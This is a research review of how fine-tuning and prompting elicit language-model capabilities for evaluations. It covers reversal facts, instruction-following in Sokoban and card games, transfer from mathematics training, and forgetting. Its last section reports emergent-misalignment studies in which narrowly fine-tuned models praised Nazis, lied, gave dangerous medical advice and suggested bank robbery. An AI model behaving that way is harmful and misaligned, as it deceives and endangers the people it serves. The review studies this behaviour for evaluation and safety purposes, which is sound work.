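Park and colleagues found the same gap in Qwen 2.5, a family of open models. They wrote 75 invented news items and 375 multiple-choice questions about their consequences. One item defines the "addiplication" of x and y as (x + y) · y, and a question asks for the addiplication of 3 and 4, which is 28. Models with three billion parameters or more did well when the news was in the prompt but poorly after plain fine-tuning on it. The gap almost closed in mathematics and coding for the larger models when they wrote their own questions and answers with the news in the prompt and were then trained on these.

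Chaudhry and colleagues replicated the gap with a stricter test, in which the model had to write out its answers instead of ranking options. As a different remedy, they used reinforcement learning to teach the model to reason about what it had memorised before answering. This worked about as well as prompting on syllogisms and, unlike the added inferences, carried over to the second hierarchy. On the celebrity reversals, it did better than plain fine-tuning but remained well below prompting. The model went through the names it remembered, recalled the description attached to each, and stopped when one seemed to match. It often chose the wrong match or never recalled the right name. Allowing the model with plain fine-tuning 16 attempts did not improve its results, so evaluators cannot rely on repeated sampling to reveal this kind of underestimate.

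The main contrary result comes from Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*. They argue that earlier comparisons often favoured one side by using different numbers of examples, models of different sizes, or too few passes through the fine-tuning data. They had 18 open models learn an artificial grammar from sample strings, and scored how well the models told valid strings from strings with one mistake. Fine-tuning did better than in-context learning on the training grammar, and was nearly perfect with 512 examples. On altered grammars the two methods did equally well, and both coped only with the smallest change.

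These findings are compatible with Lampinen and colleagues', because the two studies define a test outside the training data differently. A reversed fact follows logically from the original, so a model that can reason about the original can derive it. No method of learning could infer from the strings of one grammar how somebody will alter its rules. Prompting should therefore have an advantage mainly when the material implies the answer but doesn't state it.

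Prompting also has limits that come from a model's earlier training. Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, trained small transformers to work out linear functions from examples in the prompt. Models trained on a narrow range of functions failed outside that range, but once the range was wide enough, they could handle every function, including kinds they had never seen. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Generalization of In-Context Learning in Transformers*, found something similar with combinations of functions. A model trained only on single functions did badly on most sums of two, while one whose training included one type of sum did much better on the others. Prompting may be flexible in large models because their original training data covered so much.

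### How far this applies to elicitation

On the celebrity dataset, the best prompt clearly beat the fine-tuned model. This doesn't necessarily violate the inequality, which covers only reasonable prompts, because a prompt containing every relevant fact resembles the French–English dictionary that Greenblatt and colleagues rule out. Such a prompt gives away the answer if the evaluator is testing what the model knows, but it is an ordinary prompt if the evaluator is testing what the model can work out from material a user supplies.

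The result therefore matters most for evaluations of models whose users can supply their own documents. Suppose an evaluator fine-tunes a model on technical papers, then asks it questions without including the papers in the prompt. A user who pastes in the same papers might get better answers, especially to questions that require combining statements from different papers. A search tool could have a similar effect. In *Latent learning*, a model that failed on simple reversals solved them when the researchers put the relevant training document in its context, along with irrelevant ones. The researchers guaranteed that the relevant document was included, which a real search tool cannot do.

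An evaluator can also give the fine-tuned model the documents in the prompt, but that score isn't a reliable upper bound either. Park and colleagues found that as models learned the news through training, they often became worse at using the same news when it was in the prompt, though longer training often fixed this.

Narrow training may transfer better in ordinary elicitation, where the model doesn't have to learn anything new. *Understanding Contextual Recall in Transformers* (2026) reports fine-tuning a model on a new way of asking for facts it had already stored, using only some of the subjects. The new way of asking also worked for the other subjects, because the model had learned how to retrieve what it already knew.

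A model can still have trouble recalling facts from its original training in one direction. Berglund and colleagues found that GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but could name the celebrity when given the parent only 33% of the time. GPT-4 might recover some of the missing answers if prompted to list candidates and check the parents of each, as Chaudhry and colleagues' reasoning model did.

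Lampinen and colleagues also ran a preliminary test using a procedure instead of facts, which is closer to eliciting a skill. They invented "derivatoids", a set of rules for transforming mathematical expressions, and tested the model on combinations of rules missing from its examples. With four or eight examples, prompting generally did better than fine-tuning. More examples improved the fine-tuned model but made little difference to the prompted one. An evaluator with only a few demonstrations may therefore get a higher score by putting them in the prompt. But the unseen combinations were hardly more difficult than the familiar ones, so the fine-tuned model's weakness came from having too few examples rather than from which combinations they covered.

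## Sokoban and General Points: fixed against varied instructions

An elicitation set may contain thousands of different problems, all preceded by the same instructions. Experiments with a card game and a box-pushing puzzle show that keeping the instructions fixed can determine whether the training generalizes. In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) trained a model under one set of rules and tested it under another. SFT made the model worse under the new rules, while RL made it better.

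### A card game with a changed rule

In General Points, the model sees four playing cards and must write an equation that uses each card's number exactly once and equals 24. The prompt always states the current rule for face cards. During training, jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10. In the test, they counted as 11, 12 and 13. With the cards 2, 3, 4 and king, 10 × 3 − 4 − 2 = 24 is a solution under the training rule. Under the test rule, the same formula gives 33, so the model needs a different one, such as 13 + 3 + 4 × 2.

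The other task was to follow written directions through city streets. The model trained with compass directions as its possible moves ("north", "northeast") and then had to use relative ones ("left", "slightly right"). Both tasks had a text-only version and a version with images.

Chu and colleagues began with some SFT on a Llama model with 11 billion parameters, because without it the model rambled and RL had nothing to reward. From that common starting point they continued with either more SFT or RL, using equal amounts of computation. These are the scores under the changed rules:

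| Task | Starting point | After more SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Points, text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| General Points, images | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Navigation, text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Navigation, images | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |

The General Points scores are low throughout, and RL added only about three points, so the evidence for the paper's title comes mostly from navigation, where the scores count single steps and not completed routes. Still, the drop from 80.8% with an ordinary prompt to 1.3% after SFT directly violates the inequality if we treat the starting model as the one under evaluation. An evaluator who took the score after SFT as a ceiling would have concluded that the starting model could hardly navigate. The immediate cause was that SFT damaged the model, though more coverage in the training data might have prevented this.

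RL did not repair a model that had already had too much SFT. When Chu and colleagues tried this, the model kept applying the training rule.

### How a model learns to ignore its instructions

Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, argue that the fault lay in the training data, not in SFT itself. They kept General Points, replaced navigation with Sokoban, and trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For Sokoban, they used a search program to solve 6 × 6 boards with one box, which gave 3,981 pairs of a board position and a correct move. For General Points, they drew 10,000 examples from the 800,000 in Chu and colleagues' dataset. The instructions never changed. The moves were always Up, Down, Left and Right, and face cards always counted as 10.

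SFT again produced good scores under the training instructions. Under new instructions, scores typically rose briefly and then fell to almost zero. To find out why, Lin and colleagues measured how often an answer was valid, meaning it used the move names or card values in the prompt, whether or not it solved the problem. Validity was high early in training and then dropped quickly, so the models could follow the new instructions at first but later stopped doing so.

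The training objective allows this. Write each prompt as an instruction i and a problem s, and the correct answer as y*. If the instruction is always i₀, SFT minimises

L(θ) = E[ −log π_θ(y* | i₀, s) ],

where π_θ(y* | i₀, s) is the probability that the model gives the correct answer and E is the average over the training problems. No other instruction appears in the formula, so a model that disregards the instruction can reach the same loss as one that reads it. Lin and colleagues call their explanation the frozen-prompt hypothesis.

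### One Sokoban prompt, scored in two ways

They tested the hypothesis with what they call a fake environment. The Sokoban prompt explains the symbols and rules, lists the four permitted answers and shows the current board. Suppose that one row of the board is

`# P X _ O #`

with the player P next to a box X, then an empty square, the target O, and a wall at each end. The player has to move right twice. With the training prompt, the correct answer is "Right". The numerical version of the prompt states that 1 means up, 2 down, 3 left and 4 right, so the correct answer is "4". The fake environment shows the model this numerical prompt but accepts only the old words.

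| Model's answer to the numerical prompt | Real numerical version | Fake environment |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Correct | Rejected |
| Right | Rejected | Correct |

After SFT with fixed instructions, Qwen solved 98% of puzzles under the training instructions, 0% in the real numerical version and 93% in the fake environment. Llama's scores were 92%, 0% and 90%. Both models could still plan their moves, but they named the moves with the words used in training.

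An evaluator could easily use the same test. If a fine-tuned model fails on reworded tasks, the evaluator can score the same answers under the old instructions to see whether the model failed at the task itself or only failed to follow the new instructions.

On General Points, the explanation fits Llama, which scored 71% under the training rule and 68% in the fake environment, but not Qwen, whose score fell from 61% to 1%. Qwen still solved about a quarter of the hands when face cards counted as 5 or 7, so the rule still affected some of its answers, and something else must explain the rest of its decline.

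### Varying the instructions

Lin and colleagues remedied this by varying the instructions during training. For each Sokoban example, they drew four random words and stated in the prompt which direction each one meant. The same board could therefore require different answers, and a model could predict the right one only by using the prompt. For General Points, they trained with several values for the face cards, such as 8 for all three, or 7, 8 and 9. The success rates below come from demonstrations that contained answers without reasoning.

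| Test | Qwen, fixed | Qwen, varied | Llama, fixed | Llama, varied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban, training instructions | 98% | 91% | 92% | 91% |
| Moves named by letters | 0% | 92% | 0% | 89% |
| Moves named by numbers | 0% | 89% | 0% | 91% |
| Moves named by mixed symbols | 0% | 84% | 0% | 85% |
| Sokoban, fake environment | 93% | 0% | 90% | 0% |
| General Points, face cards 10 | 61% | 78% | 71% | 82% |
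| Face cards 5 | 23% | 71% | 0% | 64% |
| Face cards 7 | 25% | 70% | 0% | 72% |
| Face cards 12 | 7% | 9% | 0% | 10% |
| Face cards 11, 12 and 13 | 6% | 7% | 0% | 6% |

In Sokoban, training on random words generalized to letters, numbers and symbols, and lowered the score under the original instructions by at most seven points.

For General Points, Lin and colleagues' figures don't support their conclusion that varied instructions resolve the failures Chu and colleagues reported. Under the rule Chu and colleagues tested, with face cards worth 11, 12 and 13, both models stayed below 10% with varied instructions. Varying the values helped when face cards were worth 5 or 7 but hardly when they were worth 12, probably because no number above 10 appeared in training.

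They also tried penalising changes to the weights, which keeps a model close to its original state. This restored some ability to follow new instructions but often lowered other scores. With the strongest penalty of this kind, Llama scored 48–67% on the renamed Sokoban moves, but its score under the training instructions fell to 77%.

### Harder problems need worked reasoning

Renaming a move doesn't change a puzzle's difficulty, so Lin and colleagues tested harder problems separately, with 10 × 10 grids, two boxes, cards numbered 14 to 19, and hands of five cards. For these, they added step-by-step reasoning to the demonstrations. To get this reasoning, they trained another model, Qwen3-8B, on each game with RL, had it attempt every problem 16 times, and kept the correct attempts. Each cell gives Qwen's success rate, then Llama's.

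| Harder test | Answers, fixed | Answers, varied | Reasoning, fixed | Reasoning, varied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban, larger grid | 64% / 53% | 53% / 47% | 53% / 60% | 74% / 67% |
| Sokoban, two boxes | 35% / 30% | 33% / 18% | 57% / 58% | 58% / 58% |
| Sokoban, both | 19% / 8% | 9% / 12% | 28% / 24% | 40% / 30% |
| General Points, cards 14–19 | 2% / 2% | 3% / 4% | 80% / 80% | 84% / 82% |
| General Points, five cards | 0% / 1% | 1% / 0% | 26% / 18% | 29% / 23% |

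Varied instructions alone barely improved scores on harder problems and sometimes lowered them. Worked reasoning helped in nearly every case. It also largely overcame Chu and colleagues' rule change, in which face cards are worth 11, 12 and 13. Both models reached 86% under that rule, although the rule had never varied in training. In Sokoban, however, reasoning with fixed instructions did not reliably help with renamed moves, on which Llama scored only 21–43%. With reasoning and varied instructions together, both models scored at least 95%.

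Some of these gains may come from new skills learned in training rather than ability the models already had, because the training reasoning came from a different model that had practised the same game. The scores may therefore be higher than any prompt could have achieved.

The claim that SFT can match RL also needs some caution. Lin and colleagues' RL run on Llama reached only 43% on ordinary Sokoban, which made it easy to beat. On five-card hands, Llama scored 37% with RL, higher than with any version of SFT. For each method, they report the checkpoint with the best average score on the tests themselves. An evaluator who did not know in advance how the tasks would change could not choose a checkpoint that way.

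Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* that Chu and colleagues' SFT examples contained no long reasoning, and they trained models on worked solutions to Countdown, an arithmetic game much like General Points. A Qwen model with 14 billion parameters improved from 44.1% to 53.0% on graduate-level science questions. Weaker models tended to copy the length of the reasoning but not useful habits such as checking a result or abandoning a bad approach.

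### Renamed actions in other environments

Lin and colleagues acknowledge that two tasks and two base models are a narrow basis for general conclusions. Gu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT*, looked for the same effect in 16 environments where a model acts over many steps, including a simulated online shop, databases and household tasks. They renamed the available actions but kept the descriptions of what each one does.

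AgentLM-14b, a model fine-tuned on a stronger model's recorded sessions, scored 61.2 in the shop with the original names, but 4.4 and 3.1 with two sets of new names. GPT-3.5, which did not have this training, scored 46.0 with the original names and slightly more with the new ones. In one case, after Gu and colleagues renamed "click" to "press", a fine-tuned agent kept issuing "click" even though the environment's feedback listed only "find" and "press" as valid.

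Some of these results violate the inequality for a model that had no earlier training of this kind. On the household tasks, training raised Qwen3-8B's score from 46% to 51% with the original names. With the two sets of new names, the untrained model scored 47% and 52%, while the trained one scored 36.5% and 37.5%. An evaluator who fine-tuned on the original names and tested on the new ones would have reported a ceiling at least ten points below what the untrained model achieved with an ordinary prompt.

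The effect varies a great deal between environments and also depends on the length of training. In another version of the shop, training raised the same model's score from about 11 to 86, and the model still scored above 80 after the renaming. On database tasks, early training raised the score with the original names but lowered it with new ones, and further training narrowed the gap. An evaluator who watched only the original score could easily have stopped training at the wrong time.

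RL can also make a model depend on something that never changes in its training environment. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained agents with RL in one environment and tested them in four others. Scores rose by 15 to 79 points in the training environment but by only about 3 points on average in the others. After training on BabyAI, a simple grid world, a seven-billion-parameter model's score in one of the test environments, an online shop, fell from 28.6 to 10.3. BabyAI lists the valid actions at every step, and Xi and colleagues think the agent came to rely on that list, which the shop does not provide. This can't be the whole explanation, because the same training raised a smaller model's score in the shop from 15.3 to 28.4.

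### What to vary in an elicitation set

If a feature is the same in every training and test example, the test cannot show whether the model depends on that feature. Lin and colleagues' 3,981 Sokoban examples covered many board positions but only one way of naming the moves. Which features vary, and over what range, is therefore a better measure of an elicitation set's breadth than its size. For a set of hacking tasks, these features might include the wording of the request, the names of the tools, the format of the answer and the number of steps.

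Experiments with very small models support this way of counting. *Instruction Diversity Drives Generalization To Unseen Tasks* (2024) describes training six-layer networks on a million examples of rules for replacing text. The networks never learned to apply new rules when trained on fewer than 300 different ones, however many examples of each they saw, but always did when trained on 1,000 or more, even with only a handful of examples of each. *Only-IF* (2024) reports the same thresholds. These thresholds are unlikely to hold for a large model that can already follow instructions before fine-tuning, but the experiments separate the number of examples from their variety more cleanly than work on larger models does.

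As with the reversed facts, it is hard to know what to vary. Lin and colleagues varied the same features they later tested. Adding irrelevant variation may help. In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) trained agents with RL in one environment at a time and added small amounts of distracting text to what the agents saw. The added text consistently improved results in other environments. Keeping step-by-step reasoning on during training also helped preserve performance elsewhere. An environment's realism was a poor predictor of how well training in it would transfer. Training on Sokoban carried over to a simulated science laboratory better than training on household tasks did, although the household tasks look more like laboratory work.

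Even so, Liu and colleagues had to find a suitable format first, as with chess. When they presented the Sokoban board as a grid, RL did not meaningfully improve their Llama model, so they gave it the coordinates of each object instead. An initial round of SFT protected performance during later RL in the environments it covered, but performance dropped in those it left out.

More examples can still help if they add something new. In *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained models on mathematics problems with either SFT or RL, then tested them on other kinds of reasoning. SFT did worse than RL on these tests when it used one correct solution per problem, about 15,000 in all, but about equally well when it used about 138,000 solutions, as many as RL had used. The larger set covered the same problems but included more of the rare solution methods,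 and models trained on it used those methods more often on the tests.

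## Training on mathematics alone and its effect on other subjects

Mathematics problems make a convenient elicitation set because they are plentiful and a program can check the answers. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) asked whether models that get better at mathematics also get better at anything else. They surveyed more than twenty publicly available models, then trained one model on the same problems by SFT and by RL. RL on mathematics usually helped with other tasks too. SFT often helped with other kinds of reasoning but lowered scores on tasks that need little reasoning, such as following formatting instructions.

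### An index of transfer

Huan and colleagues sorted twelve benchmarks into mathematics, other reasoning and non-reasoning tasks. For each group g, containing the benchmarks B_g, they averaged the relative gain over the model from which the developers had started:

ΔR_g = (1/|B_g|) Σ (R_b,model − R_b,base) / R_b,base, summed over the benchmarks b in B_g.

The Transferability Index divides this by the gain in mathematics:

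TI_g = 100 × ΔR_g / ΔR_math.

An index of 50 means that the group's relative gain was half that in mathematics, and a negative index means that scores fell. On non-reasoning tasks, all nine SFT models in the published results had a negative index, from −3.1 to −166.3, while five of the six RL models had a positive one. On other reasoning tasks, every RL model and all but one of the SFT models had a positive index. The models differed in size, training data and starting point, so the survey alone can't show that the training method caused the difference.

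### The same problems taught in two ways

For the controlled comparison, Huan and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B-Base, an open model with 14 billion parameters that had not yet been trained as a chat assistant, on about 47,000 mathematics problems. For supervised fine-tuning (SFT), a larger model wrote the solutions, and the researchers kept only those with correct final answers. One SFT model learned from solutions with long reasoning and another from short solutions. For reinforcement learning (RL), the model made 16 attempts at each problem and earned a reward for each correct answer. The scores are percentages.

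| Group | Task | Original | SFT, short | SFT, long | RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | AIME 2024 (competition) | 13.0 | 16.0 | 52.0 | 55.7 |
| Mathematics | AIME 2025 (competition) | 9.3 | 13.0 | 37.0 | 38.0 |
| Mathematics | MATH500 | 60.4 | 77.2 | 85.0 | 87.8 |
| Mathematics | OlympiadBench | 27.9 | 22.7 | 25.0 | 33.8 |
| Other reasoning | GPQA (graduate-level science) | 42.6 | 48.7 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
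| Other reasoning | LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7 | 23.5 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| Other reasoning | ACPBench (planning) | 10.7 | 69.3 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| Other reasoning | HeadQA (healthcare exams) | 37.6 | 35.0 | 34.8 | 40.2 |
| Non-reasoning | CoQA (questions about a passage) | 10.0 | 5.3 | 1.7 | 28.2 |
| Non-reasoning | MC-TACO (common sense about time) | 67.7 | 66.1 | 38.2 | 74.0 |
| Non-reasoning | IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2 | 41.4 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
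| Non-reasoning | HaluEval (spotting invented content) | 35.7 | 3.3 | 2.3 | 40.7 |

SFT with long reasoning raised the mathematics average from 27.7% to 49.8%, and RL raised it to 53.8%. The average on other reasoning tasks rose from 30.2% to 45.3% with SFT and to 51.0% with RL (the paper prints 60.0%, but that is not the average of its four scores). On non-reasoning tasks, the original model averaged 45.7%, compared with 21.1% after SFT and 53.2% after RL. The SFT model scored 42.3% on IFEval, 27 points below the original model with an ordinary prompt, so an evaluator who took the SFT score as a ceiling would have underestimated what the model could do.

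Some of these changes are too large to be changes in ability. HaluEval requires a yes-or-no judgement, so guessing would score about 50%. The SFT model's score of 2.3% suggests that it rarely gave its answer in a form the scoring program could read. The skill may have survived, as in the dispute over SFT and changed instructions, where Lin and colleagues found that planning was intact despite scores of zero.

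The jump on ACPBench is suspicious because the same untouched model scored 54.3% instead of 10.7% when Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested it in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*. The two groups may not have used exactly the same questions, but much of the apparent gain probably came from the original model's trouble with the first test's format. This also distorts the index. SFT on short solutions has an index of 741.5 for other reasoning, against 79.6 for RL, although it lowered the scores in programming and healthcare. Nearly all of its relative gain came from ACPBench, and its small improvement in mathematics made the ratio even larger.

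### Changes in representations and output probabilities

To look for the cause, Huan and colleagues measured how far each kind of training had shifted the model's internal activity. They recorded the activity on each task, used principal component analysis to reduce it to the two directions with the most variation, and measured the distance between the average positions before and after training. On mathematics, the average shift was 8.5 for RL and 19.2 for SFT with long reasoning. On non-reasoning tasks, the shifts were nearly equal, at 36.9 and 38.2, even though the scores moved in opposite directions. The size of the shift alone therefore can't explain the lost scores.

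Output probabilities separate the methods more clearly. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which context distillation minimises, is calculated for two distributions P and Q as

D_KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(y) log [P(y) / Q(y)], summed over the possible outputs y.

The KL divergence of P from Q is the average, over outputs drawn from P, of the logarithm of how many times more likely each output is under P than under Q. It is zero only when the distributions are identical, and swapping P and Q usually changes it. On IFEval, the divergence between the trained and original models was 0.019 for RL and 0.283 for SFT on short solutions. On MATH500, it was 0.084 for RL and 0.372 for SFT.

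One test prompt asked for a resignation email with a title in double angle brackets. RL changed the ranking of 14 words and word fragments in the model's answer, while SFT changed 158, including many instances of "Wait" and "Alternatively". The SFT model had apparently learned to deliberate over a simple email as if it were a mathematics problem. However, the counts partly reflect how much each model wrote.

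### Why RL forgets less

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) argue that RL preserves old abilities because it trains a model on its own answers. A task usually has many good solutions, and RL favours those the model already tends to produce.

Suppose a model gives correct answer A 60% of the time, an equally correct answer B 20% of the time and a wrong answer 20% of the time. RL could remove the wrong answers and keep the ratio of A to B, leaving 75% A and 25% B. The new distribution's KL divergence from the original is ln 1.25, or about 0.22. SFT on demonstrations that always use B would lead to 100% B and a divergence of ln 5, or about 1.61. Both trained models are always right, but the SFT model is much further from the original. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under simplifying assumptions, RL with a right-or-wrong reward converges to the always-correct solution with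 the smallest divergence from the starting model, even without a penalty for moving away.

They trained dozens of versions of a Qwen model with three billion parameters on mathematics, chemistry questions or the use of software tools, and tested each version on six unrelated benchmarks. At equal performance on the new task, RL left the old abilities almost unchanged, while SFT reduced them substantially. Forgetting followed D_KL(π₀ ‖ π), where π₀ is the original model and π the trained one, averaged over prompts from the *new* task. A curve based on this quantity accounted for 71% of the variation in forgetting among the language models and 96% in a small image-recognition network. An evaluator can therefore estimate the risk of forgetting without knowing which old abilities to test.

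In the small network, the researchers could calculate which correct labels would change the model least. SFT on those labels caused less forgetting than RL, so the forgetting came from the choice of examples, not from SFT itself. The chemistry experiments support this. Repeatedly sampling answers from the current model and training it only on the correct ones worked about as well as full RL. A method that used fixed answers from outside the model caused about as much forgetting as SFT, even though it also trained the model to avoid wrong answers.

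Hou and colleagues found that SFT on math solutions from an RL-trained version of the same model transferred better to general reasoning than SFT on solutions from a stronger model. However, with one solution per problem, a mixture of 70% RL-trained model solutions and 30% stronger model solutions did better than either alone, so staying close to the original model isn't the only thing that matters.

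*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) contains a proof that, in a simple model with one old and one new behaviour, SFT on new data alone drives the weight of the old behaviour to zero. Mixing in old examples can prevent this. The old behaviour survives in the paper's version of RL, but this is partly an assumption because the training target explicitly includes that behaviour.

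A later experiment complicates the KL explanation. In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026) trained the same small Qwen model on science questions and identified the attention heads (components that pass information between positions in the text) it relied on. RL preserved about 68% of the original set of heads and SFT about 52%. The RL model also forgot less, even though its output probabilities had moved further from the original model's. This doesn't directly refute the KL explanation, because the researchers measured the divergence on old tasks instead of the new one and applied RL to a model that had already been through SFT.

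### Later results on transfer

Huan and colleagues may have stopped SFT too early, after one and a half passes through the data. Ren and colleagues found similarly weak transfer after one pass over 20,480 mathematics problems, but continued for eight. Scores on many other tasks fell at first, then recovered and exceeded those of the original Qwen3-14B-Base. Over the whole run, IFEval rose from 64.2% to 68.9% and LiveCodeBench from 37.5% to 55.1%. The model's answers were longest when its scores were lowest and became shorter as the scores recovered, so unusually long answers may be a sign that SFT is incomplete.

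More training did not make up for poor demonstrations. The model trained on human-written solutions of mixed quality to the same problems finished with 52.8% on IFEval and 20.4% on LiveCodeBench, both below the original model's scores.

RL can also lower scores outside mathematics. Cheng and colleagues trained on essentially the same mathematics problems as Huan and colleagues and found that RL lowered Qwen's scores on IFEval from 66.2% to 59.6%, on HaluEval from 35.8% to 29.1% and on a test of tool use from 30.9% to 22.7%. RL on the same data raised the tool-use score of Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT from 43.3% to 52.6% but lowered its scores in science and planning. SFT lowered Gemma's scores on every task outside mathematics, but Qwen scored higher on GPQA after SFT (56.1%) than after RL (47.3%). The SFT solutions probably suited Qwen better than Gemma because a larger Qwen model had written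 them.

Cheng and colleagues attribute the losses from RL to a change in the model's preferred strategies. In its solutions to 240 questions, the average number of distinct strategies per question fell from 3.24 before RL to 2.66 after. Strategies that earn rewards in mathematics become more common, and the model scores lower on tasks that need strategies that have become rare.

Transfer also depends on which subject is tested. In *When Domains Interact* (2026), RL on any of several subjects raised a small Qwen model's MATH500 score by about 20 points, but logic and puzzle scores hardly moved unless the training included logic or puzzles. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) reports a similar asymmetry. RL on chat requests improved mathematics almost as much as RL on mathematics did, but improving open-ended answers required a reward model, a second model trained to judge the quality of answers.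 Improvement in mathematics after training on other subjects is therefore weak evidence that training on mathematics will improve other subjects.

### Taking the higher score for each task

Since narrow training can push a model below its starting point, evaluators should test the original model as well and report the higher score on each task. With p̂ as the best prompt found so far, the reported score for task b is

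max{ S_b(θ₀, p̂), S_b(θ₁) }.

They should make this choice separately for each task. Across the twelve tasks in Huan and colleagues' comparison, the original model averaged 34.5% and the SFT model with long reasoning 38.7%. Taking the higher score on each task gives an average of 48.0%.

Versions saved during training are also worth testing. *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (2026) shows that RL on mathematics can make a model forget how to solve some training problems while it learns to solve others, so the last version may lack abilities that an earlier one had. Taking the highest of many noisy scores tends to overestimate performance, particularly on a test such as AIME with only 30 questions, but an overestimate is safer than an underestimate when the aim is to find the most a model can do.

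Which version of a model performs best can depend on the number of attempts. On programming-contest problems, Cheng and colleagues found that RL on mathematics and code raised Qwen's one-attempt success rate from 19.7% to 31.6%. With 1,024 attempts per problem, the original model solved 63.1% of the problems and the trained model solved 60.5%. Evaluators should therefore compare versions at the number of attempts a determined user could make, at least on tasks where the user can recognise a correct answer.

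As in the invented example with four slices, the higher score is not an upper bound, because a better prompt or test set-up may exist. On LiveCodeBench, Huan and colleagues measured 29.7% for the original model and 21.9% after SFT with long reasoning, so an evaluator with those two models would have reported the higher score, 29.7%. Ren and colleagues got 37.5% from the same original model on the same version of the benchmark, using their own prompts and settings.

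## Bad medical advice: narrow training data with a general effect

Training on a narrow subject can affect a model's behaviour far outside that subject. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to answer requests for Python code with insecure code, without warning about the flaws. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the model then praised Nazis, lied about factual questions and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations that had nothing to do with code. Researchers call it emergent misalignment when training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in general. Fine-tuning on secure code had no such effect, according to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025).

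Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the result at OpenAI and got the same effect from wrong advice in eight other subjects. After training on wrong advice about car maintenance, GPT-4o answered a request for quick ways to make money by suggesting a bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme. Reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers also caused broad misalignment.

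If fine-tuning on 6,000 examples about cars can change a model's answers about money, a narrow elicitation set might also bring out abilities that its examples don't cover. That inference depends on why the bad behaviour spreads.

### A model that gives bad advice only on medicine

In *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) tried to prevent misalignment from spreading beyond the training topic in order to learn why it spreads. They fine-tuned a chat model on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice, then tried to produce a second model that gave bad medical advice but otherwise behaved normally.

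Mixing in good advice on other subjects did not work. The model still became generally misaligned when only a sixth of the data was bad medical advice, and with less than that it learned neither behaviour well. What worked was a direct penalty on changes outside medicine. For each medical example, GPT-4o wrote a parallel one in another subject, such as finance, with a good and a bad answer. Training then minimised

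L(θ) = E_medical[ −log π_θ(y | x) ] + λ · E_other[ KL(π₀, π_θ) ].

The first term is ordinary SFT on the bad medical answers y. In the second term, KL(π₀, π_θ) is the KL divergence between the original chat model and the model being trained, measured on the other subjects. λ sets the strength of this penalty, and its best value in one set-up was a million.

| Training | Bad advice on medical questions | Misaligned answers to general questions |
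|---|---|---|
| Bad medical advice only | about 60% | about 40% |
| Diluted 1:12 with good advice on other subjects | under 5% | 0% |
| Bad medical advice with the penalty | up to 65% | 0% |

A narrow solution therefore exists, but ordinary training does not produce it. A weaker penalty could also produce a model that only looked narrow. It gave no misaligned answers to general questions until the researchers scaled up its weight change.

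### Loss, size and stability

Turner and colleagues compared the narrow and general solutions in three set-ups, each of which changed a single layer of the 48-layer model. The simplest was a steering vector, a list of numbers added to the model's internal activity. The other two were low-rank adapters (LoRA), one of rank 1 and one of rank 32. An adapter keeps a weight matrix W fixed and adds the product BA of two thin matrices, whose width is the rank.

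They called a solution efficient if it reached a low training loss with a small change. To measure this, they multiplied each learned change Δ by a range of factors c and recorded the loss on the bad medical advice at each size ‖cΔ‖. The general solution reached a lower loss in every set-up, even when each solution was scaled to the size that minimized its loss, and the narrow solution usually needed a larger change to reach its minimum. The general solution was thus better at imitating the bad medical advice that both had been trained to imitate.

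To test stability, they disturbed each learned matrix or vector x by mixing in noise y at right angles to it:

x′ = √(1 − ε²) x + εy.

At ε = 0.6, for example, x′ keeps 80% of x. The loss of the narrow solution rose faster in all three set-ups. The researchers also removed the penalty from narrow models and kept training them. Both the steering vector and the adapters reverted to general misalignment. Adding the penalty to a general model eventually made it narrow, but this is less informative because the penalty pushes directly towards that result.

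Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, looked for a narrower solution without a penalty. They trained a Qwen model on risky financial advice with different learning-rate schedules. No schedule gave a clearly better-aligned model at a similar or lower training loss. In most of their experiments, across several datasets, a lower loss went with more misalignment. Learning-rate schedules are only one way to search, so a narrow solution with low loss may still exist.

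### Why the general solution fits the data better

Oddly, a general model that gives bad answers to everything imitates bad medical advice better than a narrow model that gives bad answers only to medical questions. In the discussion under the post, one of the researchers suggested that the narrow model has to apply a condition, "if the question is medical", and that lapses raise the training loss sharply. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a general model gives every bad answer a probability of 60%. Its average loss is −ln 0.6, or about 0.51. Now suppose a narrow model gives 80% on nine questions out of ten, but fails to apply the condition on the tenth and gives 1%. Its average probability is higher, at about 72%, but so is its average loss, at about 0.66.

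A commenter objected that models are very good at recognising medical questions and could treat doubtful cases as medical. The objection seems fair, though the researcher had offered the explanation only as a possibility. Another commenter gave a simpler explanation. GPT-4o wrote the bad advice under a short instruction to be subtly misaligned, and a general change of character may be easier to learn than one that applies only under certain conditions.

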